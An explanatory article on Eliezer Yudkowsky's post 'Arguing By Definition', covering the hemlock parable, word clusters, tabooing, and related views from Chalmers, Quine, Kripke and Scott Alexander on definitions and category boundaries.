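# Arguing "by definition": Yudkowsky on settling empirical questions with words

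## What is the post about, and where does it stand in the guide to words?

*Arguing "By Definition"* is a short post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 20 February 2008. It is about arguments that something is so because of what a word means, which speakers usually mark with the phrase "by definition". Yudkowsky holds that no such argument can settle a question about the world, and that people tend to use one when other evidence threatens their conclusion. The post is the twentieth of 28 in his series *A Human's Guide to Words*, which ends with a list of 37 mistakes, three of them from this post.

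Yudkowsky begins with a speaker who notes that a plucked chicken has two legs and no feathers, and concludes that it is "by definition" a human. The joke goes back at least to Diogenes Laertius, an ancient biographer of the Greek philosophers. In his account, Plato won applause for defining man as a featherless two-footed animal, Diogenes the Cynic carried a plucked fowl into the lecture room and presented it as Plato's man, and the words "having broad nails" were then added to the definition. The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Featherless biped* reprints the passage in translation.

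Yudkowsky had told the story earlier in the series, in *Similarity Clusters*, where he focused on how the Platonists reacted. If they had really sorted things by their definition, they would have agreed that the bird was a human. Instead, they revised the definition. So they must already have had another way to tell a human from a chicken, and the definition had only ever been a rough pointer to things they could recognise without it.

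Humans form a cluster, meaning a group of things that share many properties, so that seeing some of them makes the others likely. Humans lack feathers and walk on two legs, but they also talk, make tools, bleed red and die when they drink hemlock. A plucked chicken has two legs and no feathers but lacks most of the other traits. A definition briefly states a word's meaning, and a dictionary definition usually gives just enough traits for a reader to find the right cluster, which is why Yudkowsky calls a dictionary a book of hints. A connotation is what people associate with a word beyond its stated definition. Some connotations are sound expectations, such as that a human will probably die of poison, and others are prejudice. An empirical question is one whose answer depends on how the world is and could have been otherwise, such as whether Diogenes' plucked chicken will reply if someone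 speaks to it.

### Publication and the posts around it

In 2008 Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson. His posts moved to LessWrong, the discussion site he founded in 2009, and in 2015 the series became part of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book edition of his essays. The wording hardly changed, though the LessWrong copy of *Arguing “By Definition”* has "i.e." where the book has, more correctly, "e.g.". LessWrong's users also summarized the idea in a wiki entry, *Arguing By Definition*, which describes the practice as "futile". Yudkowsky is less blunt and admits to having met correct uses of the phrase "by definition".

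He already had most of its parts in place from five earlier posts, and he took the subject further in the next one:

- In *The Parable of Hemlock*, from 3 February, he argued that no choice of definition for "human" can decide whether Socrates survives the poison.
- In *Words as Hidden Inferences* he added that to put a word on a thing is already to guess at its unseen properties, although it does not feel like guessing.
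- *Disputing Definitions* stages the old quarrel over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound, between two people who agree about everything that happens in the forest.
- *Taboo Your Words* offers a remedy, tabooing: each side restates its claim without the disputed word or its synonyms, to see what each expects to observe.
- *Sneaking in Connotations*, published the day before the post on "by definition", concerns a man who uses a dictionary entry for "wiggin", an invented word for people with green eyes and black hair, to convict a stranger of bad habits.
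- In *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, published the day after, Yudkowsky turned to definitions themselves and argued that they can be mistaken.

Yudkowsky had made the logical objection to arguing by definition seventeen days before the post appeared. He had repeated it in *Disputing Definitions*, where he warned against using the phrase "by definition" in any argument that is not about pure mathematics. The post, published on 20 February, added a claim about when people feel the need to use the phrase.

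### Three entries among thirty-seven

The closing list, "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong", followed on 6 March. Each entry describes a mistake, usually with an example, and refers back to the post that explains it. Entries 27, 28 and 29 refer to the post on "by definition". Four other entries are similar enough to these three that a reader may wonder why Yudkowsky included them all.

| Entry | The mistake | Yudkowsky's example |
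|---|---|---|
| 2 | Using an argument that, if it worked, would let a new definition change the world | If "human" did not include mortality, would Socrates live forever? |
| 3 | Presenting an empirical claim as true by definition | Hemlock must kill Socrates, since humans are mortal by definition |
| 21 | Renaming things so that a repetition looks like an inference | All mortal featherless bipeds are mortal |
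| 26 | Arguing from a definition to a connotation that it does not contain | Green eyes and black hair, so he will steal the silverware |
| 27 | Claiming "X, by definition, is a Y" | Socrates has two legs and no feathers, so he must be human |
| 28 | Claiming "Ps, by definition, are Qs" | Men are mortal, whatever herbs Socrates has been gathering |
| 29 | Claiming membership of a cluster by definition | Atheism is a religion |

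Someone who argues that Socrates is human by definition (entry 27) points to his two legs, which nobody disputes. If the listener did dispute them, they would reject the premise straight away. The speaker must therefore want to infer something else from the word "human", such as that Socrates is mortal, which the definition "featherless biped" does not mention.

In entry 28, everyone already accepts that Socrates is human, and the speaker wants to infer a further property from the word. This is usually a harmless default inference, the prediction one makes about a thing when one knows only the cluster it belongs to. But in the example, someone has seen Socrates in the fields, collecting plants that might protect him from hemlock. Yudkowsky suggests that people say "by definition" at this point because it lets them ignore such evidence.

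The claim about atheism (entry 29) has the same grammatical form as the claim about Socrates' humanity, but its problem is that atheism looks little like the central members of the religion cluster. Nobody bothers to insist that Hinduism is a religion by definition, because it plainly is one. To include atheism, the speaker has to argue that atheists hold a belief about God, so atheism answers a theological question, so it is a religion. In the post, Yudkowsky explained this case and the Socrates case together. He wrote that people insist that X is a Y by definition when they want a connotation that the definition lacks and when X is also an odd sort of Y. He split that sentence into two entries for the list.

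The logical entries, 2 and 3, come from the hemlock parable. Yudkowsky's point there is that a definition alone can establish only logical truths, which are true in every possible world and therefore cannot tell us which world we live in. This holds whatever the speaker's motive. The entries from the later post rely on this point and add a guess about motive, which makes them more useful in conversation but easier to refute. Yudkowsky seems aware of this, since he writes "almost certainly" about the motive in entry 27 and refers only to the "main time" that people feel the need for the phrase in entry 28.

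Entry 21, from Yudkowsky's *Empty Labels* (2008), describes the opposite fault to the one in entry 27. If "human" is defined as "mortal featherless biped", the argument that humans are mortal is valid but uninformative, because the definition already includes mortality. If "human" means only "featherless biped", it is informative to learn that humans are mortal, but this doesn't follow from the definition. In *Sneaking in Connotations*, Yudkowsky therefore says that announcing a conclusion already contained in the definition gives no feeling of having won.

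Entry 26, on the wiggin, is the closest to entry 27, and the two overlap considerably. An important difference is that the connotation smuggled in with "wiggin" is groundless, since nothing about green eyes makes theft more likely. Socrates very probably is mortal, so the speaker in entry 27 has reached a sensible belief but given a bad reason for it.

Although no definition can alter a fact, Yudkowsky does not think people can define words however they please. Entry 37, the last on his list, is the mistake of thinking that definitions cannot be wrong. His reason goes back to *Words as Hidden Inferences*. People could define words any way they liked if they never took more out of a word than the definition had put in, but they do take more. Someone who has drawn eleven blue eggs from a barrel and named them "bleggs" will feel the next egg shape, think "blegg", and assume it is blue. A careless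 grouping will therefore go on producing careless predictions without the person noticing. In the list, he compares someone who believes in free definition to a driver on thin ice, accelerator to the floor, who turns the steering wheel as he likes because no one angle looks special to him.

Yudkowsky lets people choose labels freely but denies that they can group things however they like. *Disputing Definitions* suggests that two people arguing about sound call their two concepts "alberzle" and "bargulum", which does no harm. But putting dolphins on a list of fish does, because anyone who reasons from the list will expect the wrong things of dolphins. It is debatable whether such a list should be called "wrong". Yudkowsky expected some readers to prefer "unwise", but kept "wrong" because he thinks people use the doctrine that definitions cannot be wrong to avoid admitting errors. His choice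 is slightly ironic, because "wrong" connotes falsehood and "leads to poor predictions" does not.

### How much of it is new?

When a reader named Tom complained in the comments under *The Parable of Hemlock* about posts that reinvent existing philosophy, Yudkowsky replied that he knew the point was "not original" and that he was only explaining it again. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had invented an opponent, arguing that Aristotle probably defined the human being as a rational animal and did not believe that every human being was rational. That may well be a fair reading of Aristotle, but it is a weaker objection to the post on "by definition", which criticizes anyone who appeals to a dictionary in an argument.

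He also names some of his sources. In *Extensions and Intensions* he credits the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad with the image of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. In *Feel the Meaning* he credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with the "Mind Projection Fallacy", which is mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the thing one is thinking about. Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, adds four more whom Yudkowsky cites openly: the pragmatist philosophers Charles Peirce and William James, and Alfred Korzybski and S. I. Hayakawa of the General Semantics movement, the source of LessWrong's saying about the map and the territory.

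Ludwig Wittgenstein anticipated the idea of a cluster in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He observed that the things we call games share no single feature but overlap the way the faces of a family do, which he called family resemblance. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis tested this and reported in 1975 that people can reliably rate how well a member of a category fits their idea of it, and that these ratings predict how similar subjects perform on several other tasks. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* traces much of prototype theory to their work. In that theory, a concept consists of properties that its members tend to have, and some members are better examples than others. Yudkowsky's contrast between Hinduism and atheism depends on this gradation. An earlier post in his series reports an experiment in this tradition, in which people thought a disease was more likely to spread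 from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins.

Yudkowsky requires more of clusters than the psychologists required of prototypes. Typicality ratings measure people's judgments, but he needs the similarities to exist in the world, because he wants to know when someone who has seen a few human traits in Socrates is justified in predicting the rest.

The rhetoric scholars Schiappa, in 2003, and Zarefsky, in 2006, had already used the name "argument by definition" for moving from a label to a judgment. For example, a speaker might call a strong company a monopoly and leave the audience to conclude that it is bad.

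Reason's survey is the most direct attempt to settle how much of the guide to words is original. It grew out of bounties that Reason offered in 2020 to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had advanced as their own. Some critics, many of them graduate students in philosophy, had dismissed the whole guide as reinvention. Reason finds that recent analytic philosophy broadly supports the guide's view of meaning and reached it first. Philosophers got there by gradually moving away from conceptual analysis, the search for necessary and sufficient conditions behind words such as "knowledge", while LessWrong started from cognitive science. Tabooing is an exception, since the philosopher David Chalmers published a nearly identical version in 2011, some years after Yudkowsky.

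Reason openly gave up on the question of precedent. The history was too large for an outsider to academic philosophy to survey, Yudkowsky had already named the sources that were easiest to find, and whether an extension of James counts as an advance or a repetition seemed to Reason largely subjective. The chapter meant to summarise the guide contains only a note that the work is in progress, so the survey never compares this post with its forerunners. The logic and the clusters are clearly older than 2008. The part most likely to be original to Yudkowsky is his diagnosis of when people say "by definition", which he based on thirteen years of noticing the phrase, with no experiment to cite.

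## Why can a definition not settle a question of fact?

In *The Parable of Hemlock*, two bystanders watch Socrates raise the cup of hemlock. One wonders whether the poison will be enough to kill him. The other, a student of philosophy, is certain it will, because all men are mortal by definition and Socrates is a man. Socrates drinks, and nothing happens. The student, unembarrassed, says it is also logically certain that if Socrates is not mortal, he is not a man.

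Both of the student's arguments are valid, but neither would have helped anyone predict whether someone would die.

### The dilemma

Yudkowsky explains this with two definitions of "human". If it means "featherless biped", anyone can see that Socrates qualifies, but nothing follows about whether he will die. His mortality does follow if "human" means "mortal featherless biped", but then nobody can call him human until they have established that he is mortal. His fluent Greek and red blood don't establish that, and neither would a DNA test. Someone would have to watch him die, which is too late for the prediction to be useful.

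Even Socrates' death might not prove he was human. If "mortal" means having a finite lifespan, he could still rise from the grave the following night, so an observer would have to wait until the end of eternity to be sure. Yudkowsky is partly joking, but the more a definition guarantees about humans, the harder it is to find out whether Socrates is one.

The student seems to escape the dilemma because he uses both meanings. He calls Socrates a man because of what he can see, which satisfies only the short definition, and then infers mortality, which requires the longer one. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky exposes the switch by replacing the word with its definition. The premise about Socrates becomes "Socrates is a mortal featherless biped", which openly assumes what the onlooker had asked about.

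The same dilemma arises for any word and any observable property in doubt. If the definition leaves the property out, the word does not guarantee it. If the definition includes it, people must check for the property before they use the word. (In mathematics a property can follow from a definition without appearing in it, which is one reason why the phrase "by definition" is respectable there.)

### What a valid argument is worth as evidence

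Yudkowsky also puts the point in terms of probability. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if one is more likely to make it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows how to use it:

odds of death afterwards = odds of death before × (probability of the observation if Socrates will die ÷ probability of the observation if he will survive)

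The student's syllogism is valid whether or not Socrates will die. The probability that it is valid is therefore 1 in either case, and the likelihood ratio is also 1. An onlooker who put the odds of Socrates' death at nine to one before hearing the argument should keep them at nine to one afterward. According to Yudkowsky's parable, the syllogism would be just as valid in a world where hemlock was a delicious treat, or where humans had never existed.

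Yudkowsky accepts that people can still learn from proofs, because "we do not always believe what we know". Anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic is already committed to an answer on whether 29,384,209 is prime, but has to calculate to find it. Likewise, someone may believe that hemlock kills humans and that Socrates is human without having put the two together, and the syllogism will then change what they expect. So the likelihood ratio of 1 strictly applies only to a reasoner who has already drawn the consequences of their beliefs. Other people can learn from a valid argument, but only what their own premises imply.

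Suppose the onlooker is 95% sure that hemlock kills every human who drinks it, and 99% sure that Socrates is human. Then he should be at least 94% sure that Socrates will die, because his chances of being wrong about one premise or the other add up to at most 6%. Making death from hemlock part of the definition of "human" would move his doubt from one premise to the other without reducing it. He would be 100% sure of the general premise, but he could no longer be 99% sure that Socrates is human, because he could not be surer of that than he is that the hemlock will kill Socrates.

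In a comment on *Arguing "By Definition"*, Caledonian objected that Yudkowsky had misdescribed the syllogism. Mortality isn't part of the definition of "human", Caledonian wrote, and doesn't need to be. People recognise humans by certain defining qualities, and they have separately observed that everything with those qualities is mortal. If repeated attempts to kill Socrates failed, they would have to give up the belief that he is human, the belief that all humans are mortal, or both, depending on how well supported each belief was.

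This is a good account of how sensible people use the syllogism. Yudkowsky says much the same in the parable, where he allows that two uncertain guesses can together predict that Socrates is vulnerable to hemlock. But it does not help the student. If "all humans are mortal" is a separate observation, the conclusion rests on induction, which means extending a pattern from observed cases to the next one, and the words "by definition" add nothing. If Socrates survives, Caledonian can also doubt the general rule. The student has made that rule true by definition, so he can only deny that Socrates is human, and he would have to do the same with every other survivor.

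### Predicting from a cluster

Yudkowsky's alternative is to reason from the cluster of people Socrates resembles. The last thirty people the speaker saw drink hemlock soon fell over and stopped moving. Socrates wears a toga, speaks Greek and otherwise resembles them, so he will probably fall over in the next five minutes. This guess could be wrong, but it is a prediction about what will happen.

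The guess depends on how similar Socrates is to other people, which no dictionary can change. If the entry for "human" read "all featherless bipeds except Socrates", he would be just as vulnerable to poison. A commenter on MinibearRex's repost of the parable, *Seq Rerun The Parable of Hemlock*, pointed out that nothing about Pluto changed when astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded it.

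Now take the witness who saw Socrates gathering plants for an antidote. To see what this report does to the prediction, assume that 98% of people who drink hemlock without an antidote die, and 30% of those who have taken one. (These numbers are invented, as are all the numbers in the table.) If there is an even chance that Socrates took the antidote, his chance of dying is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 30% = 64%.

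| What people know about Socrates | Chance that he dies |
|---|---|
| He is human, and nobody has mentioned an antidote | 98% |
| He is human and has only nine fingers | 98% |
| He is human, and there is one chance in ten that he took an antidote | 91% |
| He is human, and there is an even chance that he took one | 64% |
| He is human and certainly took one | 30% |

Socrates is human in every row, so arguing about whether he is human cannot establish which row applies. Yudkowsky therefore says that people have to discuss the details inside the category. Hemlock contains coniine, which paralyses the muscles until the victim suffocates, and the useful question is whether the antidote prevents this. Yudkowsky gives Socrates's missing finger as an example of new evidence that makes no noticeable difference, since however Socrates lost it, the loss presumably did not change his biochemistry.

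Someone who answers the witness with "but humans are mortal by definition" is insisting on the top row. The 98% figure was reasonable when all anyone knew about Socrates was that he was human, but it isn't now. Yudkowsky compares this to seeing that a coin shows heads and still calling heads 50% likely because the coin is fair, or seeing that Frodo, the hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, has nine fingers and still insisting he has ten because most hobbits do.

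The refusal can lose a person money on a bet. Someone who is 98% sure that Socrates will die should be willing to risk 49 coins to win one. If the real chance is 64%, that bet loses 17 coins on average, and at 30%, it loses 34.

A person who reasons from the cluster can also learn from a failed prediction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Socrates took the antidote, and he survives drinking the hemlock. On the same invented figures, 70% of people survive with the antidote and 2% without it, so the chance that he took it rises to about 97%. The student in the parable concludes from the same result only that Socrates was not a man.

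### Why people add the phrase

According to Yudkowsky, people add "by definition" on two occasions. One is when someone has challenged the default inference, as the witness did. Without the phrase, the speaker would have to discuss antidotes, about which he may know nothing.

The other case is when people want a connotation that the definition doesn't contain, as Danny does in *Sneaking in Connotations*. He sees a wiggin walk into a restaurant and says that wiggins commit all sorts of crimes. His sister Erda points out that he hasn't seen the man commit any. Danny produces his dictionary and predicts that the man will reach for the ketchup when his burger arrives.

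From the dictionary definition, Danny can conclude only that the man has green eyes and black hair, which everyone can see. If Danny wants to know about the ketchup, he could watch the man eat, or look for statistics on the eating habits of people with green eyes and black hair. Yudkowsky thinks people argue "by definition" instead because they are too lazy to do this work.

Yudkowsky also imagines how the word "wiggin" might have acquired its connotations. Perhaps there was once a famous wiggin with bad habits. Or perhaps somebody made the habits up and wrote bestsellers about them, and now even wiggins believe the books and act accordingly. In that last case Danny's prediction might be fairly accurate, but Danny would still need to have observed wiggins to justify it, because the dictionary definition would be the same whether or not they had read the books.

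Someone who calls atheism a religion because it answers a theological question must be using "religion" to mean anything that answers such questions. One commenter on the post denied that the word means this, but added that if it did, atheism would be a religion. That seems right, but it would show only that atheists have a view about God, which everyone already knew. If the speaker wants to suggest that atheists also hold this view on faith, or defer to some kind of priesthood, he has to look at what atheists do.

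Another commenter had insisted in an argument that Hinduism is by definition a religion, which Yudkowsky thought nobody would feel the need to do. This counts against the idea that people say "X is by definition a Y" only when X is an unusual kind of Y. It fits the idea that they say it when challenged, since nobody defends Hinduism's status as a religion unprompted.

### Tabooing the word

Yudkowsky named his remedy after Taboo, a Hasbro party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. In *Taboo Your Words*, he applies the same restriction to arguments and asks both sides to describe the mechanisms they think are at work and what they expect to observe.

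Yudkowsky's main example is an argument about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. In *Disputing Definitions*, they keep arguing over the word "sound" instead of giving it up. Albert argues that a computer can store a "sound file" that nobody has listened to. Barry suggests consulting a dictionary, but Merriam-Webster lists both a meaning that suits Albert (pressure waves in a medium such as air) and one that suits Barry (the sensation of hearing). Without the word, Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experiences, and each can accept the other's claim. If they then disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could taboo that phrase too and talk about pressure waves, and if necessary replace "wave" with the wave equation.

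People can still disagree after tabooing a word. If Albert thinks Socrates will die after drinking hemlock and Barry thinks he won't, they disagree however they phrase it. They might not have noticed the disagreement while both called Socrates "human". Yudkowsky thinks religions likewise seem more united than they are because their followers all use the word "God".

Frank Hirsch, a commenter on the post, defended definitions by saying that people need a common idea of what they are discussing. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing problems of communication from "single-player inference problems", which a person could in theory work out alone. Definitions help with communication. But someone could investigate whether Socrates will die without talking to anyone, so if two people who understand each other are fighting about the word "human", something has gone wrong.

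David Chalmers calls his version of tabooing the method of elimination. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), he counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term in it means. To test for this, they bar the term and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about, and whose resolution would help resolve the original dispute. If they find one, and the disagreement over it isn't itself verbal, something real was at issue. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal, and according to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, it would then seem right to declare it over. Albert and Barry have no such sentence about the forest, but the onlooker and the student still disagree about whether Socrates will stop breathing.

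Yudkowsky and Chalmers may have come up with tabooing independently. Reason counted it as an idea that Yudkowsky had published before Chalmers, but in a footnote Chalmers mentions a 2005 talk, "65,536 Definitions of Physicalism", in which he had already applied the method in some detail to the view that everything is physical. Yudkowsky's post dates from 2008, though he says in it that he had practised the skill for years.

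The two methods differ in how much they ban. In a dispute about free will, Yudkowsky would ban "choose", "decide" and "responsible" as well as "free will". Chalmers starts by banning only "free will". If people still disagree about moral responsibility, he takes that as a sign that the dispute may be real, though he would then consider banning "moral responsibility" too. He also lets people introduce new labels, such as "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, and ask whether they disagree about either. *Taboo Your Words* warns against inventing a replacement word, although Yudkowsky himself had invented "alberzle" and "bargulum" for Albert and Barry.

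Yudkowsky and Chalmers differ more seriously over whether a disagreement can be real if people cannot state it without the disputed terms. Suppose two people agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they give up "conscious", "experience" and every similar term, they may have no way to state their disagreement. Under Yudkowsky's instructions, which allow only outward observables and interior mechanisms, they would have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers thinks they may still have a real disagreement, because some concepts are so basic that nobody can express them in simpler terms. He calls these bedrock concepts, and suggests "ought" and "exist" as other possible examples. He admits that he has no foolproof way to identify them, and that some philosophers, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that no real question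 about consciousness remains once people have settled what a mind can do. Tabooing the word "conscious" cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether doing so leaves out a real question.

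## When is "by definition" a sound argument?

Yudkowsky advises readers to delete "by definition" from their vocabulary, except in mathematics. The first correct use he noticed outside mathematics was by the physicist Richard Feynman, and he has noticed others since. He doesn't quote Feynman's use, and when a reader of *Arguing “By Definition”* asked whether he could recall it, he said no and pointed to a comment by another reader, botogol, as a correct use.

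Yudkowsky lists "by definition" with "Hitler", "God" and "absolutely certain" as a warning sign of a bad argument. He bases this on his impression rather than on statistics, and some readers had a different impression. One hadn't noticed the pattern, and more often saw people argue without checking that they meant the same thing by their words. Another, a graduate student in mathematics, often saw valid uses. Years later, a commenter on *When Arguing Definitions is Arguing Decisions*, a post about disputes over labels, claimed that people usually add the phrase to point out a fact their opponent is ignoring, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's account.

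The closest thing to data comes from a reader who searched their own sent emails for "by definition". They found a few uses of the kind Yudkowsky criticizes, and a legitimate kind that they use "fairly often". They gave no totals, and one person's emails wouldn't show how common each kind is in general. People probably also remember the phrase best from arguments that annoyed them, which would make them overestimate how often it goes with bad reasoning.

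### Where a definition is enough

The graduate student's example of a valid use was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The student wrote that this follows from the definition of the integers but is certainly not trivial. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. (A proof also needs axioms, but mathematicians lay those down too.)

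The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives a simpler case, a two-line definition of powers: m⁰ = 1, and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ × m. A pupil who expects 5⁰ to be 0 is wrong by definition. From the same two lines, the pupil can work out that 5² is 25 and prove that 5ᵃ × 5ᵇ = 5ᵃ⁺ᵇ for all whole numbers a and b from 0 up, though neither line states this rule.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post used the circle to show the limits of such reasoning. All the points in a plane at a given distance from a center form a circle by definition, so every theorem about circles applies to them. The definition does not imply that they are a place for Wiccan rituals, a social group or an experimental rock band founded in Finland in 1991, all of which the commenter had found under "circle" on the web.

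Outside mathematics, the phrase works best when a term's meaning is stipulated by the parties, a rule or a theory. The reader who searched their emails had mostly used it to remind people of such meanings. In Agile software development, where teams work in short rounds called iterations, a team's "velocity" is the sum of the original estimates for the features it completed in the last iteration. Velocity is therefore by definition something the team observes, though novices sometimes take it to mean the amount of work to plan next and ask how far to lower it when a developer goes on vacation. If the team finished features estimated at 3, 5 and 8 points, its velocity is 16, regardless of how many people will be away next month.

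The same reader had played Nomic, a game in which the players change the rules. One rule might define a player's "Loudness" as the number of emails they sent to the group in the past seven days. Someone who sent only one message that week, a furious one in capital letters, would then have a Loudness of 1. Another player could fairly say this was true "by definition", because Nomic players follow the literal wording of a rule.

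Stipulating a new meaning for a word that people already care about is riskier. In *Definitions Don't Prove Anything*, Galef (2010) objects to an argument by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had defined a moral action as one that increases human welfare or flourishing. He wrote that if she rejected the idea of behaving that way, she would be acting immorally "by definition", or at least amorally. Under his definition, this means only that she would not be increasing human flourishing. Most people would also take it to mean that she ought to act differently, but he needed a further argument to show that.

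People often have to argue about the definitions of words in contracts. A commenter on *Disputing Definitions* imagined ordering a "blegg" from a catalog and receiving a furry blue cube that doesn't glow in the dark and contains neither vanadium nor palladium. The seller refuses a refund and the buyer sues. Yudkowsky replied that the dispute is less about a definition than about what the seller expected the buyer to expect, and how the law applies to those expectations. He accepted that inventing new words would not help here, because the buyer and seller have already acted on the old one.

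If the catalog defines a blegg as a blue egg that contains vanadium, the cube is by definition not a blegg, and the court need only look at its shape. If the catalog has no definition, someone has to find out what buyers and sellers usually mean by "blegg", which is an empirical question. Statutes work similarly. If a bylaw bans motor vehicles from a park and defines them as anything with wheels and an engine, a ride-on lawnmower is by definition banned, even if the council never thought of lawnmowers. A judge might read an exception into the bylaw, but that isn't guaranteed.

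In all these cases, once people agree on the other facts, such as which features the team finished, the conclusion claims no more than the definition contains. Logicians have a precise version of this condition for stipulated definitions, called conservativeness. If people can use a definition to prove a sentence that doesn't contain the new term, they must also be able to prove the sentence without the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, nobody should be able to establish new things about the moon by mere stipulation.

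The velocity example meets this condition, since anyone could have added up the estimates without the word "velocity". "Socrates will die of hemlock" doesn't contain the word "human", so a definition of "human" that was enough to prove it would do more than give a word a meaning. The buyer's refund meets the condition even though "the seller owes a refund" doesn't contain the word "blegg", because the debt arises from the seller's promise, which does contain it, and the definition only clarifies what the seller promised.

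Pointing out that a claim is true by definition is sometimes useful because it shows how little information the claim contains. One commenter's example was the warning that too much of something is bad for you. This is true by the definition of "too much", so you can't learn from it how much is too much.

People who use "by definition" soundly would lose little by following Yudkowsky's advice, because they can cite the definition instead, for example by saying that the rule counts emails or that the catalog promised an egg. Someone who says that atheism is by definition a religion would lose more, because they would have to state their definition of "religion" and listeners could then see how little follows from it.

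### Would better definitions solve the problem?

Frank Hirsch, whose defense of definitions prompted Yudkowsky's remark about "single-player inference problems", thought the post blamed definitions for how careless or malicious arguers misuse them. Such people define a word one way and draw conclusions from another meaning. Hirsch compared definitions to a carving knife, which he would keep even though careless people cut themselves. He likened an argument without definitions to one with an unbound variable, a symbol with no assigned value. His remedy was to hold people to the definition they gave, as literally as a djinn grants wishes, even if they wish they had said something else.

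His remedy works against anyone who switches meanings, as Danny does with "wiggin". But it doesn't help in the antidote example, where the student can use "human" in the same sense throughout and still ignore the witness who saw Socrates gathering plants. Yudkowsky's reply to Hirsch is strongest here, because someone investigating alone has nobody to misunderstand but could still make the student's mistake.

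Hirsch answered that he saw no problem with such inferences as long as everyone knows what they are about. The student and the witness do know this, but they still have to find out whether the antidote works.

The graduate student gave another reason for caution, even with careful definitions. A long argument may start from a subtly flawed definition, which the audience has forgotten by the time they hear the controversial conclusion. Anyone who objects before the speaker reaches the main idea seems pedantic.

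### Quine and Kripke

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a distinction between truths that depend only on what words mean and truths that depend on the world. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that anyone could separate them cleanly. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) called "No unmarried man is married" a truth of logic because it stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only if one may replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man". Some philosophers said that one may do so by definition, and Quine asked who had defined it that way, and when. He didn't accept a dictionary as the answer, because its editor is an empirical scientist who reports how people already use the word. He thought "definition" had acquired "a dangerously reassuring sound", no doubt from its frequent use in logic and mathematics.

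Quine allowed one clear exception to his doubts, a new term introduced purely as an abbreviation. "Loudness" in Nomic comes close to this. So far, his doubts don't apply to stipulated definitions, and they strengthen the case against arguing from a dictionary. Someone who quotes a dictionary to show that atheism is a religion is citing a finding about how English speakers talk.

Quine's broader claim is more awkward for Yudkowsky. Quine held that people test their beliefs against experience as a group, not one at a time, and that no single sentence can be split into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on fact. When an observation conflicts with their beliefs, they can keep any sentence they like if they change enough of the others. They can also revise any sentence. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle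 that either a statement or its negation is true. If he is right, there may be no definite answer to whether "humans are mortal" is part of the meaning of "human" or a well-supported generalization.

This does not justify the student's reasoning in the hemlock parable. By declaring that Socrates was not a man, he keeps "all men are mortal" true whatever happens, and Quine agrees that anyone can do this with any sentence. But Quine also regards science as a tool for predicting future experience, and a sentence protected in this way can't help the student predict whether Socrates will die. On Quine's view, the student has chosen poorly which belief to revise, while Yudkowsky would say he has mistaken a logical truth for a prediction.

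The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that philosophers had often used "true by meaning", "necessary" and "knowable without observation" interchangeably. Saul Kripke argued that a statement can be necessary without being true by meaning or knowable without observation. He and the philosopher Hilary Putnam held that water is H₂O in every possible world, so a different clear liquid in the lakes of some other world would not be water. But "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". People used the word for centuries before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and chemists had to discover what water is made of.

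If Kripke is right, one step in the parable needs correcting, because a sentence that is true in every possible world can still be informative, unless it follows from meanings alone. On his view, "Water is H₂O" is true in every possible world, but chemists learned something about their surroundings when they discovered it. A common explanation is that they learned which substance people had been calling "water", and that could have been a different one. Yudkowsky's conclusion about definitions still holds, because nobody discovered the composition of water by consulting a dictionary. Someone who insists that the liquid in a glass is H₂O "by definition", because it is water, still has to check that it is water.

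In another of Kripke's examples, people seem to learn a fact about the world by definition. Suppose detectives introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for the man who murdered certain victims. They then know, without further investigation, that if one man committed the murders, Jack the Ripper is that man. This could have been otherwise, since the same man might have died in childhood and murdered nobody. But the detectives are no closer to catching him, and they have learned nothing they could state without the new name.

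### Can people draw a boundary badly?

Yudkowsky thinks a category boundary can be wrong, and his example is a list of fish that includes dolphins. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014) that a boundary can be stupid but never factually incorrect. He imagines a time traveler telling King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, like a cow, and not a *dag*, like a herring. Solomon replies that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea. He needs to decide which ministry should manage whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has the people who work on ships. Alexander says it is a fact that whales have tiny hairs, but that there is no fact about whether they are fish. He compares categories to national borders and says that a United Nations committee that gave Tel Aviv to Palestine would be making a foolish decision but not a factual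 error.

Alexander wrote this to defend classifying transgender people by the gender they identify with. He said that doing so redraws a boundary to spare people severe distress, and is therefore neither true nor false. Zack Davis disagreed and replied in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) without naming Alexander. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis later called that post a "stealth reply".

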